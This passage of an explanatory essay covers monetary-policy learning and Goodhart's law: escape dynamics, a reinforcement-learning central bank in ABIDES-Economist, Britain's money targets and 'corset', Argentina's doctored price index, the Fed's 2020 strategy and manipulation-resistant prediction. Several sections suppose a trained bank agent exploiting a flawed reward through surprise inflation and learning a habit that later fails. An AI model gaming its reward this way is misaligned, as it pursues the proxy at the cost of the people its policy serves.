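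To discover its mistake, the government would have to change average inflation for long enough that people came to expect the new rate. Cho and colleagues call this an "experimentation trap", and a learned bank could fall into it during training. Training adds randomness to the interest rate, but if it is drawn independently each quarter, households can't anticipate it, and the agent sees only the effects of surprises. The agent would learn that a little extra inflation raises output and would shift its rule towards more inflation. A better experiment would change the bank's average inflation for a whole run and give households time to adjust.

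### Escapes from high inflation

The government in these models can also escape high inflation by luck. Suppose that for several periods, chance shocks raise unemployment whenever inflation is unexpectedly high and lower it whenever inflation is unexpectedly low. In the example, the shocks cancel the usual effect of surprise inflation, and unemployment stays at 5% whether inflation is 4.7% or 5.3%. The government then estimates a weaker trade-off between inflation and unemployment, so it cuts inflation. Because people expect the cut, unemployment doesn't rise, and the new data weaken the estimated trade-off further. QuantEcon calculates that on the most likely path, the estimated effect of a point of inflation on unemployment shrinks from −1 to −0.02, and inflation falls from 5% to 0.12%.

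Such escapes depend on how quickly the government discounts old data. *QuantEcon's Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* simulates a version in which the government also considers the two previous periods. When the government weighted every observation equally, inflation stayed near 5% throughout a run of 1,000 periods. When each observation lost 2.5% of its weight per period, inflation averaged 1.41% and was below 2% in 77% of periods.

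The low inflation didn't last. Once inflation is low and steady, the only variation left comes from surprises, so the government gradually rediscovers the short-run trade-off as memories of the high-inflation years fade. Inflation then climbs back towards 5%. *QuantEcon's Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* uses the government's initial beliefs to explain why governments in some earlier simulations escaped once and stayed near zero inflation.

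In Cho and colleagues' theory, escapes are rare when new data change the government's beliefs very slowly. QuantEcon finds that escapes are frequent at the rates used in the simulations. It also reports that a later correction by Williams changes the calculated escape rate for the version with past periods, but not for the simpler example above.

Sargent and Söderström use the theory to give a second account of how the United States brought down inflation in the 1980s. In the usual account, policymakers had tried to buy lower unemployment with higher inflation, found that inflation rose while unemployment on average did not fall, and learned the correct theory from economists. In Sargent's account, they kept re-estimating a flawed relation between inflation and unemployment, and the data eventually led them to lower inflation. A method that ignores the Lucas critique would then do better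 than a government that has correct beliefs but cannot commit itself. The model shows that this could have happened, but not which account is true, since both lead to high inflation followed by low inflation.

*QuantEcon's The Lost Conquest*, based on work by Sargent and Williams (2025), suggests that a central bank can also learn the wrong lesson from success. It examines why the Federal Reserve was slow to raise interest rates when inflation surged in 2021, using an artificial Fed that re-estimates how long inflation lasts and how strongly it responds to the output gap. By 2019 the artificial Fed's estimates implied that inflation faded quickly and hardly responded to output, so it recommended waiting. With its estimates fixed at their values from 2000, it would have raised rates above 4% before the real Fed raised them at all.

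The recommendations had a correlation of 0.95 with actual rates from 1991 to 2025, which is less impressive than it sounds because each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and the artificial Fed is penalized for large changes. QuantEcon also mentions a rival explanation based on government spending and debt. The argument about learning is stronger. A bank that reliably fights inflation makes it short-lived, so an econometrician who looks only at the data may conclude that inflation is short-lived by nature. In QuantEcon's example, measured persistence falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5 as the bank responds more strongly to inflation. An agent trained on data from a successful central bank could therefore learn that it has little need to act.

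### An economy without inflation surprises

The formula λbȳ can't predict inflation in ABIDES-Economist, because nothing in that economy corresponds to b. Its households see each quarter's wages and prices before they decide how much to work, so nobody agrees to a wage based on a mistaken forecast. Dwarakanath and colleagues give neither households nor firms a forecast of inflation, and their production equation has no term for inflation surprises. The average annual price ratio of 1.02 in their tests is therefore not evidence against the theory of inflation bias.

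The flaw in the reward carries over to ABIDES-Economist. In the economists' models, correct expectations return output to its natural level, so the bank gains nothing from its bonus. ABIDES-Economist does not guarantee this return, so the bank's incentive to push production up could last longer than in the classic theory.

The remedies carry over only in part. A lower λ would still weaken the bank's incentive to pursue production. Walsh's penalty and Svensson's target would still lower the inflation rate the bank prefers, but the right size for either depends on b. Designers would have to replace b with a measurement of how the interest rate affects both production and prices. If extra production came with *falling* prices, a penalty on inflation would encourage the bank to pursue even more production.

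Designers could add the missing channel by having firms and households agree on wages a year in advance, based on forecasts that the households learn. This seems feasible because the household that Chen and colleagues trained started with inflation expectations about 5–7% away from the optimal ones and narrowed the gap as it learned. A bank trained at the same time could increase its reward with surprise inflation during that early phase and learn a habit that stops working later.

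The order of training would then matter as much as the reward. PSRO trains each new rule for the bank against households whose rules are fixed. Unless those rules already respond to the bank's past behaviour, the bank can gain by surprising the households, and training should lead towards the inflation bias. Regret would not reveal the problem, because it would be zero at 14.5% inflation. Neither the bank nor the households could gain by changing their behaviour alone, although everyone would prefer 2%.

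If households instead retrained fully for each candidate rule before the bank received its score, higher average inflation would bring no extra output, so the bank's best average inflation rate would be its target, even with the squared bonus. Training would be much slower, and the bank would still deepen slumps, because households can't anticipate a shock that arrives after they have agreed on wages.

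## Targets in real monetary policy: British money, Argentine prices and the Federal Reserve

In models of inflation bias, the problem is an output goal that is set too high. Real authorities have also had trouble with the numbers they used to measure success. When British officials tried to restrain inflation by limiting the growth of bank deposits, banks moved business to places where it wasn't counted in the statistics. Argentina's government altered its own price index. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) adopted a new strategy in 2020, a few months before inflation began to rise sharply. Nobody gamed that strategy, but economists disagree about how much it delayed the Fed's response.

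### Why money growth seemed a good guide

The case for watching money starts from an identity:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times an average pound changes hands in a year. If velocity is stable, money growth of 10% and output growth of 2% imply inflation of about 8%. A government that slowed money growth to 5% could then expect inflation of about 3%.

A money target requires a definition of money. In Britain, M1 was cash plus deposits people could spend immediately, and M3 added other bank deposits, many of which paid interest. In 1970 two Bank of England economists, Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, estimated how the amount of money people held depended on incomes and interest rates. At the time, the authorities set direct ceilings on bank lending. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that these ceilings had no statistically significant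 effect on M3 in the estimates. This suggested that removing the ceilings would not make M3 jump, and the Bank used this argument to reassure the Treasury.

The Bank had good reasons to want the ceilings gone. The ceilings froze the structure of the banking industry and didn't control credit very well. Companies had agreements that let them borrow up to a set amount whenever they liked, so borrowers decided how fast lending grew, and they borrowed early if they expected tighter controls.

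### The 1971 reform and Goodhart's remark

On 14 May 1971 the Bank of England published a plan to abolish both the ceilings and the cartel through which the big banks fixed their interest rates, and to control credit mainly through interest rates. The reform took effect that September. In 1973 M3 grew by 28%, according to the Bank's *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, while M1 grew by less than 6%.

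The estimates had missed the cause because the cartel had kept the spread between lending and deposit rates constant, so nobody could estimate its effect. After the reform, banks competed for business by raising the rates they paid on deposits while keeping loans cheap, and at times the spread turned negative. Companies could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it elsewhere, which bankers called "round-tripping". If a company borrowed £1 million at 10% and deposited it at 11%, it earned £10,000 a year, and M3 rose by £1 million without anyone spending more.

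One of the Bank's main tools for restraining lending made things worse. The Bank required banks to place "special deposits" with it, and they replaced the funds by bidding for more deposits. This pushed deposit rates up further and made round trips more profitable.

In the first half of the 1973–74 financial year, M3 rose by £3,700 million, about £1,000 million more than officials had forecast. A Treasury analysis attributed perhaps a third of the forecasting error on bank lending, or about £300 million, to round-tripping. A narrow spread between loan and deposit rates also inflates M3 because companies pay bills with borrowed money instead of drawing on their deposits. Goodhart still considers much of the increase artificial, but he accepts that monetary policy was too loose. Inflation later peaked at over 25%, and economists dispute how much of that came from money growth and how much from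 oil prices and wage indexation.

Goodhart predicted part of this in February 1971, when he advised the Bank to concentrate on M1 because the reform would make M3 misleading. The Bank forwarded a weaker version of his advice and left out the suggestion to keep a power to cap deposit rates. Over the next few years M1 stayed close to what the earlier estimates implied.

Goodhart remarked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data will "tend to collapse" once the authorities use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, unlike the Lucas critique. Several countries had targeted the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, seemingly most severely for the targeted measures. Gerald Bouey, governor of the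 Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The evidence from 1975 has a weakness, because officials who choose the measure with the best record will tend to choose one that has been lucky. Its performance will probably fall even if nobody tries to control it. The Bundesbank study had the same problem because it selected the best of thousands of rules. Luck explains why the chosen measure should decline towards the average, but not why it should end up worse than the others. The British case also doesn't fit the law exactly. Britain had no published money target until 1976, so the reform, rather than a target, broke the relationship between M3 and incomes.

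### The corset

Goodhart helped design the policy that best illustrates his law. In November 1973 Edward Heath, the prime minister, demanded a way to slow money growth without raising interest rates further. Within days, Goodhart had proposed penalizing banks that bid for too many interest-bearing deposits. The scheme, which became known as the "corset", began on 17 December 1973 and lasted until February 1975. The authorities brought it back twice, first between November 1976 and August 1977 and then for two years from June 1978.

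Each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow at a set rate, such as 8% over the first six months. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. From November 1974 the share was 5% of the first three percentage points of excess, 25% of the next two and 50% of anything beyond that. A bank with a limit of £1,000 million and deposits of £1,060 million would have had to deposit 5% of £30 million, 25% of £20 million and 50% of £10 million, or £11.5 million. For each additional £100 of deposits in the top band, the bank paid interest on the full £100 but could lend at most £50.

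The easiest way to avoid the penalty was to keep a loan off the bank's books. The bank guaranteed a company's written promise to pay, called a bill, instead of taking a deposit and lending it to the company. The company then sold the bill to an investor who might otherwise have held a deposit. The company got its money and the investor held a safe, easily sold asset, but the bill was not counted under the corset or in the money statistics. The Bank of England tracked the bills held outside the banking system, known as the "bill leak".

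| Date | Corset | Bills outside the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1973 | About to begin | £350 million |
| Early 1975 | First period ends | £500 million |
| Late 1976 | Second period begins | £320 million |
| Spring 1977 | On | £430 million |
| Early 1978 | Off | £150 million |
| Summer 1978 | Third period begins | £710 million |
| Spring 1980 | Third period ending | Nearly £2,700 million |
| After abolition | Off | Under £500 million |

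By a rough calculation, the bill leak's 1980 peak was between 4% and 5% of sterling M3 (£M3), which governments had targeted since late 1976. £M3 was M3 without foreign-currency deposits. The target range was only four percentage points wide, so the bill leak alone could determine whether the government appeared to meet its target.

Banks had other ways around the corset. When they expected it to return, they took in extra deposits beforehand so that their limits would start from a higher base. The Bank responded by calculating the third period's limits from deposits in earlier months. Some specialized banks persuaded customers to borrow from larger banks on the days officials collected the figures. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, anyone could hold sterling deposits abroad. The governor asked British banks not to exploit this, but had no authority over foreign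 ones.

The Bank argued that counting the bills as money would not have solved the problem, because companies would then have lent to one another directly, which would have been harder to measure. Many traders were at least able to estimate the bill leak and add it back to the money figures.

The corset had some success. Banks bid less aggressively for deposits, and round-tripping became less profitable. Banks paid few penalties until 1980, but they may have either restrained their lending or avoided the rules. Each launch also came with other measures, such as spending cuts or higher interest rates, so nobody can isolate the corset's effect on money growth. When the corset ended, business returned to the banks' books, and £M3 rose by more than 5% in one month. Officials couldn't tell how much of the rise was new lending and how much was lending that had already existed off the books.

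### The £M3 targets of the 1980s

Margaret Thatcher's government made £M3 the center of its plan to reduce inflation. Its *Medium-Term Financial Strategy*, from March 1980, set a target range of 7–11% for £M3 growth in 1980–81, falling to about 6% by 1983–84. In the first year £M3 grew by nearly 20%, partly because the corset ended. The government met its ranges in 1982–83 and 1983–84, but only after raising them.

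By March 1986 the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, had concluded that the latest range was too low. In his budget speech (Hansard, *Monetary policy*), he said that broad money had grown far faster than national income throughout the decade without threatening inflation. He set a higher range of 11–15%. M3 then grew by 19%, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1987), and the government set no target for broad money in 1987–88.

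Inflation had meanwhile fallen from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. If the government had followed its money target literally, it would have tightened policy in a deep recession to correct an excess of money that wasn't causing inflation. Lawson argued that high real interest rates and financial innovation had made deposits more attractive as savings. People held more money but spent it less often, so velocity fell.

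This explanation also suggests why the target was so hard to hit. The government raised interest rates to slow the growth of £M3, but higher rates gave savers, who were not trying to evade anything, a reason to move money into deposits included in £M3. Raising rates could therefore reduce spending and inflation while worsening performance against the target.

### Argentina's price index

Argentina's government interfered with the measurement of inflation. Annual inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistics institute and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10% that year, while expected inflation reached 30% in surveys.

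Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, built an independent price index from prices on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket. A program recorded the price of every product each day from October 2007 to March 2011. Cavallo combined these prices using official category weights and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

| Country | Online inflation, yearly average | Official inflation, yearly average |
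|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The online index also matched official inflation in Brazil and Colombia, so the method does not explain the Argentine gap. Over the whole period, online prices in Argentina more than doubled while the official index rose by 35%. A second supermarket gave a similar result, and so did an index limited to goods under government price controls. The data cover food, drink and household products, which make up about half of Argentina's index, and leave out most services. The 20% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of overall inflation, but the limited coverage can't explain why official figures for the same goods were so much lower.

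The official series still rose and fell with the online one, and the monthly correlation between them was higher in Argentina than in any of the other countries. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking one-third of online inflation. He suggests that officials may have changed only the final figure, which would have required the cooperation of far fewer people than altering thousands of prices. The official index would have scored very well on a check of correlation alone, because dividing every number by three does not change the correlation.

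A central bank that applied Taylor's formula to the official inflation figure instead of the online one would have set its interest rate almost 18 percentage points too low. Argentina's central bank did not follow the formula, and its policy was expansionary anyway. Official poverty figures were also too low. Using online prices, Cavallo estimates that 25.9% of the population was poor, compared with 9.9% in official data.

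The government may have reported low inflation to reduce the interest on bonds linked to the index, or to understate future tax income in the budget, some of which it would have had to share with the provinces. Cavallo thinks it more likely that officials wanted to hide what they expected to be a temporary rise in 2007 and then found it increasingly hard to admit the truth. They seem to have known the real figure, since they raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012. They also allowed a higher inflation rate in the GDP statistics, which few voters follow. Using the consumer index in those statistics would have implied implausibly fast economic growth.

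In February 2011 the government threatened economists who published their own inflation estimates with large fines and jail. Cavallo could continue because his program collected Argentine prices from abroad. The International Monetary Fund had more formal powers but moved slowly. In July 2011 it found Argentina in breach of its duty to supply accurate data, and on 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure (IMF, 2013). Cavallo and Rigobon (2016), in *The Billion Prices Project*, date the end of the manipulation to December 2015, after voters had elected a new government. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure on 9 November 2016, once Argentina had repaired its index.

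The price measure in ABIDES-Economist also misses large changes in the cost of living, but only because of how its designers wrote the formula. In Argentina, the people who benefited from a low inflation figure controlled how it was calculated.

### The Federal Reserve's 2020 strategy

The Fed's statistics were sound, and the dispute is about its goals. Congress requires the Fed to promote maximum employment and stable prices, and since 2012 the Fed has defined stable prices as 2% inflation. For most of the following decade inflation was below 2%, even when unemployment fell to a 50-year low in 2019. In response, the Fed changed its strategy for both employment and inflation on 27 August 2020.

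The first change concerned employment. Let e be employment minus its maximum sustainable level, in per cent. The older, symmetric goal corresponds to this loss:

λ × e²

The new strategy promised a response only to "shortfalls" of employment, which corresponds to a one-sided loss:

λ × min(e, 0)²

Here min(e, 0) equals e when employment is below its maximum and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.25, employment 2% below its maximum gives a loss of 1 under either goal. Employment 2% above its maximum gives a loss of 1 under the symmetric goal and 0 under the one-sided goal. The Fed didn't publish these formulas, but they capture the difference in wording.

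A one-sided goal creates a small inflation bias, as in Cukierman's argument about central banks that fear recessions more than booms. If unforeseen shocks typically move employment by 2% in either direction, the bank behaves as if its employment target were 0.8% too high. With the values used earlier for the gap target (λ = 0.25 and b = 0.5), this adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation.

The second change was to aim for inflation that *averages* 2% over time. After a period of inflation below 2%, the Fed would aim for moderately more than 2% for a while. The strategy did not require a matching period of low inflation after an overshoot, and it did not specify how many years to average over.

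That omission mattered because the same strategy could justify either raising rates in autumn 2021 or waiting, depending on when the average began. On the Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), inflation averaged about 1.6% a year from 2017 to 2020. Inflation of 3.6% in 2021 would have brought the five-year average to 2%. Actual inflation that year was about 6%, so on a five-year average the Fed had made up the shortfall well before December. But an average that started in 2012, when the Fed adopted its target, would still have been only about 1.8% at the end of 2021.

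### Did the strategy delay the rate rises?

The Fed kept its policy rate near zero until March 2022, and inflation peaked at about 7% that summer. The best evidence that the strategy contributed to the delay is the guidance the Fed based on it. In September 2020 the Fed promised to keep the rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum, inflation had reached 2%, and inflation was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. In December 2021, with inflation near 6%, the Fed said it still expected to wait for maximum employment. *The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, lists both the one-sided averaging and the focus on shortfalls among the 2020 strategy's problems.

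The employment formulas explain little of the delay. For most of 2021 the Fed judged employment to be below its maximum, where the symmetric and one-sided losses are identical. The word "shortfalls" could still have mattered by discouraging the Fed from acting early if it expected the labor market to become too tight.

Other evidence points to a mistaken forecast. Fed officials expected the price rises of 2021 to fade as supply problems eased. With 6% inflation, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 10% if there is no output gap and 9% if the gap is −2%. Reasonable disagreement about employment therefore could not have justified a rate near zero unless inflation was about to fall by itself. QuantEcon's artificial Fed recommended waiting for the same reason. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank had not adopted the Fed's employment rule, yet they first raised rates in December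 2021 and July 2022 respectively, and inflation exceeded 10% in both economies.

In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, argued that the planned overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that arrived was neither intentional nor moderate. This fairly explains where the inflation came from, but it is less convincing about the timing of the response, since the Fed's guidance made a rate rise conditional on employment. The strategy probably delayed the first rise by some months. Because rate rises work slowly, starting in autumn 2021 would have lowered inflation mostly after the peak.

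Employ America (2025), a research group that favors full employment, argues that the strategy's shortfalls language corrected earlier policy failures and was instrumental in the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession. Critics of the strategy leave out this possible benefit. Government spending and reopening after the pandemic also drove the recovery, so it is hard to measure how much credit the strategy deserves, or how much blame.

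### The 2025 revision and the Fed in late 2026

The Fed reviews its strategy roughly every five years. It held ten public events for the second review, according to Reeve's *The Federal Reserve's 2025 Monetary Policy Framework Review* (2025). On 22 August 2025, its policy committee unanimously approved a new statement. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025) describes the new statement as suited to a broad range of economic conditions, whereas the 2020 version had focused on low inflation and low interest rates.

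The committee dropped the one-sided averaging and returned to a plain 2% goal. It also dropped the word "shortfalls", a change Powell attributed to communication problems. But it did not fully return to the symmetric employment loss, because its members accept in the new statement that employment may at times exceed current estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability. High employment is therefore a reason for caution about inflation but does not in itself count as a failure.

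Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell in 2026. *We have a task force for that* (Campbell, 2026) reports that at his first press conference, in June, he announced five task forces on his policy priorities and refused to give guidance about future rates. In September the Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point to 3.75–4%. At the press conference for that meeting, Warsh put PCE inflation at about 3.6% in August and restated the 2% objective (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

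On 28 October the Fed left its interest rate unchanged. Warsh acknowledged in his opening statement that inflation had exceeded the goal for nearly six years. He announced no new strategy, but one of the committee's eight meetings in 2027 will deal only with strategy, and he expects two such meetings in 2028.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them:

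- **Regressional.** The proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing the highest proxy scores also selects for luck or error. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get some tall, poor players.
- **Extremal.** Pressure on the proxy moves the system outside the range in which the correlation held.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal moved together in the past, but changing the proxy does not change the goal.
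- **Adversarial.** Other people have their own goals and manipulate the proxy to achieve them.

The British case alone includes all four, which is why "Goodhart's law" is a vague diagnosis of what went wrong.

| Episode | Who gamed the measure | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most stable measure of money | Nobody | Regressional |
| M3 after the 1971 reform | Borrowers making round trips | Extremal |
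| The corset | Banks | Adversarial |
| £M3 in the 1980s | Nobody | Causal |
| Argentina's price index | The government | Causal and adversarial |
| The Fed's 2020 strategy | Nobody | Extremal, if any |

Some of these labels are debatable. The round trips were a kind of gaming, but the companies wanted easy profits and had no interest in M3. Their behavior surprised officials because the spread had moved outside the range in the existing data. The causal label fits £M3 in the 1980s because higher interest rates could raise £M3 while lowering inflation.

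Argentina is an extreme causal case, since altering a published number does not change prices in shops. It also reverses the usual adversarial case, in which companies game a regulator's target. Goodhart anticipated this, pointing out that authorities with a target have an incentive to show they have met it, and may change their own behavior or overlook manipulation by others.

Of the three cases, the Fed's fits Goodhart's law least well. The Fed adopted its 2020 strategy in response to a decade of low inflation, and conditions soon moved far outside that range, which resembles the extremal form of the law. But the Fed's inflation measure kept tracking prices. A vague goal and a bad forecast caused the trouble, and both can be explained without Goodhart's law.

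### Predictions that people can manipulate

Nearly 50 years after the Sydney remark, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) applied the adversarial case to prediction in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They consider a model trained on unmanipulated data and later used on people who can alter its inputs, though doing so takes effort or money. For example, a bank might use a model to predict whether borrowers will repay, and borrowers who understand the model might change whatever it measures.

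Suppose a model predicts β × x from an input x. A person gains one unit of benefit for each unit the prediction rises, but loses (c/2) × m² units by raising x by m. The person does best with m = β/c, which makes the prediction too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, the person raises x by 0.5 and the prediction is 1 unit too high. If the designer halves β, the error falls to a quarter of that, because the person raises x by half as much and each unit of increase has half the effect on the prediction.

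With several inputs, the error is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. Ridge regression, a standard method in machine learning, adds a penalty on that sum. Statisticians usually use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but Hennessy and Goodhart show that it is also a sensible defense against manipulation. Lasso, a related method that removes many inputs, makes sense when the cost of manipulation rises extremely steeply.

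The usual penalties can be wrong when the cost depends on the percentage by which people change an input. In the simple version, the error then becomes β²x²/c, so someone with twice the input causes four times the error. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a different method for both this case and the ordinary one. For each candidate set of slopes, the designer calculates how people would respond, alters the training data accordingly, and measures the prediction error on the altered data. The designer then keeps the slopes with the smallest error.

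This builds the Lucas critique into training, but it requires the designer to know what manipulation costs. The Bank of England would have struggled to estimate that cost for the corset. Exchange controls made it hard to move a sterling deposit abroad until the government abolished them in October 1979. The cost then dropped abruptly, and any limit based on the old cost would have been out of date.
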